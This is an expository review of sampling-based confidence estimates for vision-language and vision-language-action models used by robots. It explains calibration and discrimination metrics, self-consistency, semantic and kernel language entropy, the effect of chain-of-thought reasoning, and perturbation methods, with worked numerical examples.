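# Sampling-based confidence estimates for vision-language models in embodied tasks

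## What confidence means for a robot and how it is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. Roboticists use VLMs to answer questions about what a robot's camera sees and to check whether the robot has finished a task. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the mug on the shelf", and produces the robot's motor commands. Both kinds of model make mistakes, which can lead a robot to break something or injure someone. A confidence estimate is a number meant to indicate how likely a model's output is to be right.

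Sampling-based methods estimate a model's confidence from how much its answers or actions vary. They draw several outputs for the same input, reword the request, alter the image, or compare versions of the model with different weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They treat disagreement among the results as a sign of likely error. The usual alternative is to ask the model how sure it is. To compare these methods, one has to know what event the confidence number refers to and how to score that number against what happened.

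### Three jobs and their events

Robots use vision-language models for three jobs, and one robot may need all three. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that answers questions about a scene and tracks whether a step is complete, while a separate vision-language-action (VLA) model produces the movement.

When a VLM answers a question about a scene, its confidence is an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. *CommCP* (2026) uses confidence to decide when a robot exploring a space should accept an answer to a question about it. The VLM gives a probability to each of four options. The software also asks the VLM whether it is confident about answering from the current view, and takes the probability of "Yes" as a relevance score. The robot accepts an answer only if exactly one option's probability, multiplied by the relevance score,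 exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, an option with probability 0.95 and relevance 0.6 scores 0.57, so the robot keeps looking. *Spatial-Semantic Uncertainty in VLM-Based Target Search* (2026) notes that miscalibrated confidence can make a robot stop searching too early or continue unnecessarily.

Some questions have no single right answer, such as "What colour is the chair?" in a room with three chairs. If a model gives one colour a high probability, it is unclear what that probability means, because the question doesn't specify which chair. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found that current agents fail to recognize ambiguous or underspecified questions and rely on textual cues more than on visual evidence.

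A model that judges success looks at a recording of a finished attempt, and its confidence is about whether that attempt succeeded. Roboticists call an attempt a rollout, which runs from the first observation to success, failure or timeout. According to *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), these verdicts are used to set training rewards, filter training data, rank competing robot policies and decide whether to retry. Most systems treat the verdict as ground truth, but across 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, the best of 13 judges reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.77. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 0.5.) A judge can also output a probability. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained one to do this by weighing "success" against "failure" in a single pass. Confidence in a progress judgment refers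 to a narrower event. Hansen and Xu sort video frames into five bands from 0 to 100% complete, so confidence there would mean the chance that a frame belongs in the chosen band.

For a model that chooses actions, it is useful to define confidence as the probability that the current attempt will eventually succeed. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, interpret a VLA's confidence at each moment as this probability, given what the robot has observed and the action it is about to take. The probability depends on the policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) as well as on the scene, so a better policy should have higher confidence in the same scene.

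The probabilities inside a VLA refer to the next action, not to the success of the task. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which uncertainty about the action doesn't mean the task is likely to fail. If human demonstrators opened and closed an empty gripper at random while moving the arm, a policy trained on their data will be very unsure about the gripper, even though the gripper has no effect on the outcome at that point. Conversely, after a robot has dropped a glass, the attempt cannot succeed, but the VLA may still give its next movement a high probability. Zollo and Zemel saw signs of this in simulation, where average confidence on successful and failed attempts differed most about halfway through and converged again near the end.

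The success probabilities of a task's steps can't simply be multiplied to get the probability that the whole attempt succeeds, because step errors may not be independent. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a true success probability of 0.95. The whole task succeeds about 60% of the time if errors are independent, but 95% of the time if all ten steps always fail together. The step probabilities are accurate in both cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point formally for software agents and finds in real traces that step errors depend on one another.

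### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. A robot trained only on cupboards with handles has epistemic uncertainty about how to open one that opens with a push. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the situation itself. A robot that must say whether a closed, opaque tin contains coffee cannot learn the answer from training on other tins. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the standard example of a fair coin toss.

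*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot policy's epistemic uncertainty as doubt about which actions the training demonstrations imply. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when demonstrators solved the task in several valid ways, or when the results of physical contact are random. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. New demonstrations help a robot that doesn't know how to open a push-open cupboard, while a robot that doesn't know what a tin contains has to look inside.

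That second remedy also shows that the boundary is less firm than the definitions suggest, because the robot's "irreducible" uncertainty becomes reducible once it can open the tin. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue that the distinction breaks down in this way whenever an agent can ask questions or gather information. They also show that published definitions contradict one another, and they cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. A score labelled "epistemic" may therefore measure much the same thing as one labelled "aleatoric".

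Neither kind of uncertainty is the same as a probability of failure. A robot may open an unfamiliar cupboard on the first try, and a policy that gives similar probabilities to grasping a mug by its handle and by its rim may succeed with either. Testing whether an uncertainty score predicts errors requires comparing it with outcomes.

### Tokens and temperature

A language model produces text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is:

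p(token) = exp(z / T) / Σ exp(z′ / T), where the sum runs over all tokens

If a model gives the candidates "mug", "bowl" and "jar" scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature T = 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so ten draws will usually include more than one answer. At T = 0.1, "mug" gets more than 0.9999 and the draws will almost always agree, although the model's scores have not changed. Temperature thus affects any confidence estimate based on repeated answers or token probabilities. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, found that token probabilities at T = 0.1, a common setting for producing answers, carried little information about which answers were wrong. For short answers, a second pass at T = 1 recovered much of this information. The second pass has to be a fresh generation, because one different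 token changes the probabilities of all later ones.

Some VLAs work the same way, with tokens that stand for small ranges of movement. Others use flow matching, which starts from random noise and turns it into a sequence of movements over several steps. SmolVLA, the policy that Keller and colleagues studied, takes ten such steps to produce 50 consecutive actions. Flow-matching models don't provide token probabilities, but starting from different noise gives a second sample.

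### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are separate measures of how good a confidence score is. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases given 80% turn out well. Discrimination is how well the score ranks good cases above bad ones, regardless of the exact probabilities it gives them.

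In the formulas below, N is the number of cases, cᵢ is the confidence in case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the cases into M groups, or bins, of similar confidence. It then averages the gap between each bin's mean confidence and its success rate, weighted by the number of cases nₘ in the bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |success rateₘ − mean confidenceₘ|

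A variant, ECE₂, squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root of the average. Both measures need a lot of data, and robot experiments often have only about 50 attempts. With 50 attempts split into ten bins of five, a perfectly calibrated predictor whose confidences all lie near 0.8 would have an ECE of about 0.13 by chance alone.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

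Brier = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use a standard decomposition of it into two parts. If η is the true success rate among cases that receive confidence c, then

Brier = average of (c − η)² + average of η(1 − η)

The first part of the Brier score measures miscalibration. The second is small when the confidence score separates the cases into groups that nearly always succeed and groups that nearly always fail. The same paper extends the Brier score to attempts in progress by comparing the confidence at time t with the final outcome, which gives one Brier score for each moment of the task.

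Negative log-likelihood (NLL) also rewards both qualities but punishes confident mistakes more severely:

NLL = −(1 / N) × Σᵢ [yᵢ ln cᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − cᵢ)]

A failure that received a confidence of 0.99 adds 0.98 to the Brier sum and 4.6 to the negative log-likelihood (NLL) sum. At 0.999, the Brier penalty rises only to 0.998, while the NLL penalty rises to 6.9 and has no upper limit.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

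AUROC = P(c of success > c of failure) + ½ P(c of success = c of failure)

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Coverage at a fixed risk puts the ranking in terms of work done. The robot acts only when confidence reaches a threshold τ and otherwise stops or asks for help. Coverage is the share of cases in which it acts, and risk is the error rate among those cases:

Coverage at risk r = the largest coverage(τ) for which risk(τ) ≤ r

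A model with accuracy a can reach at most a / (1 − r) under a perfect ranking, up to a limit of 1, as Seifi and colleagues note. On short answers about images, with a permitted risk of 20%, the best single method they tested reached 0.51 against a ceiling of 0.78. (Conformal prediction is a way of choosing thresholds with a statistical guarantee.)

### Two predictors with the same calibration error

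Suppose a robot succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts. Predictor A gives every attempt a confidence of 0.8. Predictor B gives 0.95 to 80 attempts, of which 76 succeed, and 0.2 to the other 20, of which 4 succeed.

| | ECE | Brier | NLL | AUROC | Coverage at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Predictor B | 0 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.875 | 0.80 |

Both are perfectly calibrated, since the confidence in each bin equals the success rate, which is 0.8 in A's single bin and 76/80 = 0.95 and 4/20 = 0.2 in B's two bins. A's squared error is 0.2² = 0.04 for each success and 0.8² = 0.64 for each failure, so its Brier score is 0.16. B's squared errors add up to 7 over the 100 attempts, so its Brier score is 0.07. For AUROC, there are 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of one success and one failure. B ranks 76 × 16 = 1,216 of them correctly and ties on 368. Counting each tie as half,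 its AUROC is (1,216 + 184) / 1,600 = 0.875. A ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. An operator who tolerates failure in one attempt out of ten can let the robot proceed with B's 80 high-confidence attempts, but can't use A to choose any attempts because A gives them all the same confidence.

Confidence scores can also rank outcomes well but be poorly calibrated. Halving all of B's numbers would leave its AUROC at 0.875 but raise its ECE to 0.40 and its Brier score to 0.25, worse than A's. This fault is easier to repair, because a simple rescaling fitted to past outcomes can correct B's numbers, but no rescaling can make A's identical scores differ.

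Robot data look much like the example. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence scores during execution on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, with a VLA that succeeded in about 91% of attempts. Of the four methods compared, a constant equal to the past success rate had the lowest ECE, 0.017, but its AUROC was 0.5 and its Brier score was 0.094. The paper's own score had a higher ECE, 0.062, but a better AUROC, 0.876, and a better Brier score, 0.068. Seifi and colleagues found the same problem with VLMs. After recalibration, every method had an ECE of 0.11 to 0.13, no better than a constant prediction, while the Brier score ranked the methods in much the same order as AUROC.

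A Brier score needs a baseline too, because easy tasks produce low scores. Always predicting the success rate p gives a score of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at 80% success and 0.04 at 96%. Zollo and Zemel report success rates and Brier scores for 22 combinations of VLA and task set, with confidence taken from the VLA's token probabilities before the first movement. In all 22, the Brier score is worse than p(1 − p). The comparison is a little harsh because nobody knows the exact success rate in advance, though a robot's operators usually know it approximately.

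AUROC can also make a confidence score look better than it is. B's results would be the same if the predictor had only looked up the task, giving high confidence to 80 attempts at "put the cup on the table" and low confidence to 20 attempts at "fold the towel". Such a score helps in deciding which tasks to give the robot, but it cannot predict which towel attempts will fail. Keller and colleagues found that the established evaluation on one LIBERO task set mainly rewards telling tasks apart and only weakly tests how well a score ranks attempts at the same task.

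### What makes a score usable

A usable confidence score tends to be lower when the model is wrong, matches the observed success rate, is available before the robot has to act, and stays reliable when conditions differ from those it was calibrated in. Low expected calibration error (ECE) alone is not enough, because a constant score equal to the model's average accuracy can achieve it without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

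A confidence score ranks errors well enough to be useful if its AUROC is well above 0.5, preferably within single tasks, and its coverage is worthwhile at the risk the job permits. Its probabilities are reliable if its ECE is low and its Brier score is also below the p(1 − p) of a constant forecast. The ranking is enough for a robot that only has to send the least confident tenth of its cases to a person, but a robot that must weigh a 5% chance of breaking a glass against the inconvenience of calling someone also needs reliable probabilities.

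To arrive in time, a confidence estimate has to keep pace with the robot and give warning while someone can still act on it. On the same hardware, Huang and colleagues measured 712.9 milliseconds per query for a method that averages over reworded instructions and 64.9 milliseconds for their own, which needs no repeated queries. Lin and colleagues object to final-step confidence scores because they come too late to act on. According to *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026), a failing attempt may also show only a brief spike of uncertainty near the onset of failure, which averaging over the whole attempt dilutes.

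Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training or calibration and those of use, such as a new kitchen, dimmer light or a camera knocked out of position. A score is robust to shift if its ranking and its probabilities still hold under the new conditions without refitting. Few experiments test this directly. Zollo and Zemel worked in simulation, mostly under the conditions for which developers had tuned the models. Huang and colleagues tested altered scenes, but they first recalibrated their score on labelled attempts from each altered set, and a robot that has just arrived in a new kitchen has no such labels.

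## Asking the same question several times

The simplest sampling method randomly samples several answers from the model to the same question about the same image and measures how much they agree. If a robot asks ten times whether a drawer is closed and gets "yes" nine times, the confidence in "yes" is 0.9. Researchers call this self-consistency. Semantic entropy and kernel language entropy extend the idea to free text, where differently worded answers can mean the same thing.

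### Counting agreement

Self-consistency takes four steps:

1. The software sends the model the same image and question K times, with the temperature above zero. Each run starts afresh, so earlier answers can't influence later ones.
2. It extracts a short answer from each text, so that "Yes, the drawer is shut" and "yes" both become "yes".
3. It counts the extracted answers and picks the most common one, A*.
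4. It reports the share of the K answers that match A* as the confidence.

If aₖ is the k-th extracted answer, the formula that Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, use amounts to

Self-consistency = (number of answers aₖ equal to A*) / K

The method needs only the model's text, so it also works with commercial models that hide their token probabilities.

A robot can act on the majority answer, which sometimes also improves accuracy. When Welch and colleagues had an eight-billion-parameter VLM reason about visual maths problems, taking the majority of ten answers raised accuracy from 70.4% for single answers to 73.6%. The robot can instead act on one answer generated at a low temperature and use the samples only to judge it. The confidence should then be the share of samples that match that answer, even if another answer is more common.

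The share of matching answers isn't necessarily a calibrated probability. In *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation*, Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026) asked a VLM to predict a person's next action from first-person kitchen videos, a prediction that a robot working beside someone might need to make. They ran the model five times per clip at a temperature of 0.8, and each run listed ten candidate actions. They then combined the lists in three ways, one of which was the share of runs that agreed on each rank. On both sets of videos, a single run had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) for the top action than any of the three combinations. The share of agreement is also a coarse measure with five runs, because it can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

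### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting works if the software can reduce each answer to "yes" or "no". But if the robot asks "What state is the drawer in?", the answers might include "It's closed" and "The drawer is shut", which a simple count would treat as a disagreement.

Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning first. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be too. A second language model makes these checks. If a share p_C of the answers falls in group C, then

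Semantic entropy = −Σ_C p_C ln p_C

The score is 0 if all K answers have the same meaning and ln K (about 2.30 for ten answers) if they all have different meanings. This version, called discrete semantic entropy, only needs the number of answers with each meaning. Another version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed similarly.

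Suppose ten answers about the drawer fall into three groups:

| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drawer is closed | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| The drawer is slightly open | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| The drawer is open | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |

The semantic entropy is 0.95. It would also be 0.95 if the last two answers had been "That is a cupboard door", although those answers would show much more confusion about the scene. Semantic entropy depends only on whether answers have the same meaning, not on how close different meanings are.

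Kernel language entropy takes that closeness into account. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, put the similarities between answers into a matrix, scale it so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and compute the entropy of its eigenvalues λ:

Kernel language entropy = −Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ

The matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and they add up to 1, so they can play the part of probabilities. A simple matrix for the drawer has one row and one column per group, with entries

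Mᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ √(pᵢ pⱼ)

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity of groups i and j, from 0 to 1, and every group has a similarity of 1 with itself. "Slightly open" entails "open", but "open" doesn't entail "slightly open". As entailment holds in one direction out of two, let their similarity be 0.5, and let "closed" have a similarity of 0 with both. The two "open" groups then form a block with 0.2 on the diagonal and 0.1 off it. The eigenvalues of the whole matrix are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.90.

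If the similarity were 0, the eigenvalues would be the original shares and the entropy would equal the semantic entropy, 0.95. If it were 1, the two groups would merge and the entropy would fall to 0.67. Semantic entropy is thus a special case of kernel language entropy, as Nikitin and colleagues prove in general.

In practice, they usually work with individual answers instead of groups. They treat the answers as points in a network, with a weight Wᵢⱼ on the link between answers i and j that depends on how far each entails the other. If D is the diagonal matrix that holds each answer's total link weight, the similarity matrix is

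M = e^(−tL), with L = D − W

This is called a heat kernel because it describes how heat placed on one answer would spread along the links in time t. Answers with strong links or many shared neighbours have high similarity. The software then rescales the matrix so that its diagonal sums to 1.

Semantic entropy and kernel language entropy were first tested on text-only models. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. Nikitin and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and measured AUROCs of 0.77 for semantic entropy and 0.84 for kernel language entropy on trivia questions, and 0.74 and 0.87 on biomedical ones.

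Grouping the answers can introduce errors. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model was asked when a television service launched and sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. A robot could have the same problem with "the drawer is closed" and "the top drawer is closed". If the robot only needs to know whether it can drive past, a question with a fixed set of answers is safer.

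### What ten agreeing answers can show

Ten identical answers seem like strong evidence that the model will keep giving that answer. Let d be the probability that a new sample disagrees with it. The chance of ten agreements in a row is (1 − d)¹⁰. The largest d for which this chance is still at least 5% is

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If a model gives the same answer ten times out of ten, its true disagreement rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. A robot that treats those ten matching answers as certain may be relying on an answer when the model would give a different one about a quarter of the time.

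More samples lower the bound, which is roughly 3/K after K unanimous answers when K is large. It falls to about 10% after 30 unanimous answers and to 5% after 59.

Small samples also tend to underestimate entropy, because they miss rare answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared discrete semantic entropy from various numbers of samples with a reference value from 100 samples. Ten samples gave too low a value on average, and the gap narrowed as the number grew. The paper proposes a correction borrowed from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen only once. On biomedical questions, this reduced the mean squared error of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model's entropy estimates from 2.04 to 0.73. But the correction can't do much when all ten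 answers have the same meaning, because no meaning appears only once and so there is no sign that any are missing.

The second, more serious limit is that repeated sampling can miss an error the model makes consistently. Suppose a shadow makes an open drawer look closed, and the model answers "closed" 98% of the time. The chance that ten independent answers are all "closed" is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the robot will usually see perfect agreement on a wrong answer.

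| Samples | Highest disagreement rate compatible with unanimity | Chance that the model with the 98% error is unanimous | Its average agreement with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 26% | 82% | 98% |
| 30 | 10% | 55% | 98% |
| 100 | 3% | 13% | 98% |

If a drawer is open but the model says "closed" 98% of the time, 100 samples will probably include at least one different answer. This doesn't help the robot detect the error, because it would see the same pattern if the drawer were closed and the model said so 98% of the time. More samples give a better estimate of how often the model says "closed", but no information about whether that answer is right.

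Raising the temperature doesn't solve this either. If the model chooses between two single-token answers, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers a probability of 98% to 87.5%, but it does so whether the answer is right or wrong, so the ranking of answers by confidence stays the same.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors in text-only models. They drew 15 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's main answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on sets with only self-consistent errors, which is about chance level or worse, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on sets with only inconsistent errors. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because the samples agreed on every error in the first sets. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer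 inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If this pattern holds for VLMs, checking whether samples agree will detect a smaller share of errors as models improve.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change with the random draw, and they note that it doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. Detecting systematic errors requires changing something other than the draw, such as the model. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made self-consistent errors on some questions, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

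### Twelve open models compared

In September 2026, Seifi and colleagues published the most thorough test of these scores on VLMs, a comparison of methods that need no extra training. They used twelve open models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and five benchmarks of questions about images. They ran one benchmark, MM-Vet, twice, asking first for short answers and then for detailed ones.

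Each model gave its main answer at a temperature of 0.1. GPT-4o compared that answer with a reference and labelled it right or wrong. For semantic entropy and kernel language entropy, each model produced ten more answers at a temperature of 1, and a seven-billion-parameter language model checked which ones entailed each other. The researchers repeated everything with three random seeds.

They also tested token entropy, which needs no comparison between answers. At each step of an answer, it measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

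H = −Σ p(token) ln p(token)

The version in the table uses the highest value in the answer. At a temperature of 1, it requires one extra run. The numbers are AUROCs averaged over the twelve models.

| Method | Model runs | Short answers | Sentences | Long answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
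| Semantic entropy, 5 samples | 6 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Kernel language entropy, 10 samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Kernel language entropy was the best of these methods at every answer length. Over all benchmarks it also beat the methods that ask the model about its own confidence, though one of those did better on sentence-length answers. It takes 11 model runs, one for the main answer and ten for the samples. The entailment checks add 90 calls to the second model, or fewer if some answers are identical. On short answers, its AUROC is 0.01 higher than that of token entropy at a temperature of 1, which takes two runs.

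Comparing whole answers is more useful when answers are long, because whether a long answer is right depends little on any single token. In two runs of MM-Vet with the same questions, the AUROC of token entropy fell from 0.74 to 0.57 when the models had to answer in detail, while that of kernel language entropy fell only from 0.81 to 0.75.

Sampling is less useful for short answers because the samples often don't differ. Ten samples fell into an average of 1.4 groups on ScienceQA and 2.3 on MMMU, the two multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with five or six on the other benchmarks. When all ten samples choose the same option, the semantic entropy is 0, so all such questions get the same score.

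Semantic entropy is still useful despite this collapse. On ScienceQA, it had an AUROC of 0.79, the same as token entropy at a temperature of 1. The models got 85% of these questions right, so disagreement among the samples was probably a fairly reliable sign of an error. On MMMU, where they got only 46% right, semantic entropy's AUROC fell to 0.68, below token entropy's 0.72. With more errors overall, more of them could go undetected because the samples all agreed.

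Robots often need answers in this short form. Chen's success judge answers with a single "true" or "false" token, and *CommCP* gives the model four options. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, ask VLMs to label what a mobile robot sees as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Seifi and colleagues didn't test robot tasks, so we can only infer that sampled answers would collapse in the same way here. That inference seems safe for yes/no questions, which have only two possible answers.

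The more elaborate scores also have no advantage over self-consistency when there are only two possible answers. Semantic entropy falls whenever the majority share rises, so it ranks cases in the same order as self-consistency. Kernel language entropy accounts for how similar answers are in meaning, which doesn't help here because "yes" and "no" contradict each other.

If the answer is a single token, even sampling is unnecessary as long as the software can read the token probabilities. The probability of "true" at a given temperature is the share of "true" answers that an unlimited number of samples at that temperature would produce. Chen's judge computes it in one pass, at a temperature of 0.9, after a small correction to the scores of the two tokens. If the probability is 0.8, the share among ten samples will typically be off by about 0.13:

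√(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) ≈ 0.13

Drawing ten samples would take ten times as much compute as reading the answer's probability directly from the model, and would give a less precise estimate of that probability. Sampling is still worthwhile if the model's provider hides the probabilities, or if the model reasons in writing before it answers, because the final token's probability then depends on the particular reasoning the model wrote.

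### When the model reasons first

Many VLMs now write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning. For example, a model asked whether a drawer is closed might describe the gap above the drawer front and the position of the handle, conclude that the drawer is closed, and then answer "yes". Welch and colleagues tested how this reasoning affects confidence scores.

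The researchers gave four open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the same questions with and without an instruction to reason first. They also tested a version of the eight-billion-parameter model trained to reason without being told to. The questions came from four benchmarks: MathVista, which has visual maths problems; MMMU-Pro-Vision, which has expert-level questions; OK-VQA, which requires general knowledge about what a picture shows; and Oxford-IIIT Pet, which asks for the breed of a cat or dog. Oxford-IIIT Pet served as a control because reasoning should help little with it. For the scores that need several answers, they sampled ten.

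Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio. It starts from a curve that shows how the error rate falls as the system rejects more and more of its least confident answers:

Rejection ratio = (area between the score's curve and random rejection) / (area between a perfect ranking's curve and random rejection)

A value of 1 means the score ranks all wrong answers below all right ones, 0 means it is no better than rejecting answers at random, and a negative value means it is worse than random. The table gives results for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. "Probability" is the probability the model gave to the tokens of its final answer, and "agreement" is self-consistency. "Prompted" means the model was instructed to reason, and "trained" refers to the version that always reasons.

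| Benchmark | Probability, no reasoning | Probability, prompted | Probability, trained | Agreement, no reasoning | Agreement, prompted | Agreement, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| MathVista | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

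Answer probability ranked errors better than agreement did in all 16 combinations of the four models and four benchmarks when the models answered without reasoning, but agreement was better in 15 of the 16 when they were prompted to reason. The comparison is slightly uneven because agreement is measured for the majority answer and probability for a single answer, but the accuracies of these answers differ by only a few percentage points.

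Reasoning makes answer probabilities less useful because the model has in effect chosen its answer before writing it down. If the reasoning ends with "so the drawer is closed", "yes" is almost certain to come next, whether or not the drawer is closed. The probability then measures how well the answer fits the reasoning. Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning. In one of their examples, a model gave a length as 3 inches instead of 2 both with and without reasoning, but its probability for the wrong answer was higher with reasoning.

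They tested this explanation in several ways. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, which is evidence against the alternative that length alone inflates confidence. Answers that appeared more often in the reasoning had higher probabilities, even among the wrong answers.

In the most direct test, the researchers took 3,900 OK-VQA questions for which the reasoning mentioned the final answer, blanked out every mention, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 that the model achieved without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This is good evidence that the mentions themselves cause much of the drop in the rejection ratio when the model reasons, at least on OK-VQA. The MathVista result is harder to interpret because blanking out random tokens made the ranking much worse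 there, perhaps by breaking up the calculations.

Agreement avoids the problem because each sample comes with its own reasoning. If r is a line of reasoning and a is an answer, the overall probability of the answer is

P(a) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(a | r)

The probability of the final tokens gives only P(a | r), the probability of the answer given the one line of reasoning that the model wrote. Suppose a model's reasoning leads it to answer that the drawer is closed half the time and open the other half, and it assigns its answer a probability of 0.99 each time. Any single answer will look almost certain, but ten samples will split roughly evenly, showing that the model is undecided.

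Besides drawing several samples, a method has to compare the answers. Welch and colleagues also tested a score that averages the log probabilities of the ten sampled answers without checking whether they match. With prompted reasoning, its rejection ratio on MathVista fell from 0.440 to 0.279, while the agreement score's ratio rose from 0.345 to 0.684.

Reasoning also made agreement better calibrated. Its ECE fell in all 16 combinations, for instance from 0.242 to 0.135 for the eight-billion-parameter model on MathVista. The share of agreement still needs recalibration before it can serve as a probability.

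Sampling takes more computation because the model has to reason K times. On MathVista, the eight-billion-parameter model's direct answers were one or two tokens long. When instructed to reason, it wrote an average of 168 tokens before answering, and the version trained to reason wrote 1,373. Ten samples from the trained version take almost 14,000 tokens per question. Running the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Fewer samples also work, though the ranking gets gradually worse.

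Agreement's rejection ratio fell with prompted reasoning for all four models on the pet-breed benchmark, but rose for all four on each of the other three benchmarks. A plausible explanation is that recognizing a breed depends mostly on what the model picks up from the image, and all ten lines of reasoning start from the same image. If the model mistakes one breed for another at the start, further reasoning is unlikely to correct it. Checking whether a drawer is closed is closer to recognizing a breed than to solving a maths problem, so agreement among reasoned answers may be less useful to a robot than the MathVista results suggest.

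## Changing the wording or the image

Repeated sampling shows how much a model's answers vary for one image and one wording. Perturbation methods change the wording or the image between answers in ways that should make no difference. If the model answers "yes" to "Is the drawer closed?" and "no" to "Is the drawer shut?", one of the answers must be wrong, and both deserve less confidence because they depend on the wording.

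Perturbation can expose some errors that repeated sampling misses. Suppose again that a shadow makes an open drawer look closed and the model answers "closed" 98% of the time. Brightening the image slightly may weaken the shadow enough to change the answer. But if the drawer still looks closed in every version, the model will keep giving the same wrong answer. A model that hardly uses the image will also look stable, because changing the image hardly affects its answer.

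### Harmless changes and changes of meaning

A perturbation is only useful if it leaves the right answer unchanged, which depends on the question as well as on the perturbation.

| Change | Harmless for | Can change the right answer to |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring the image | "Is the drawer closed?" | "Is the mug to the left of the bowl?" |
| Cropping the edges | "What colour is the chair in the middle?" | "How many mugs are on the table?" |
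| Darkening the image | "Is the drawer closed?" | "Is the lamp on?" |
| Replacing "mug" with "cup" | A table with one mug | A table with a mug and a teacup |

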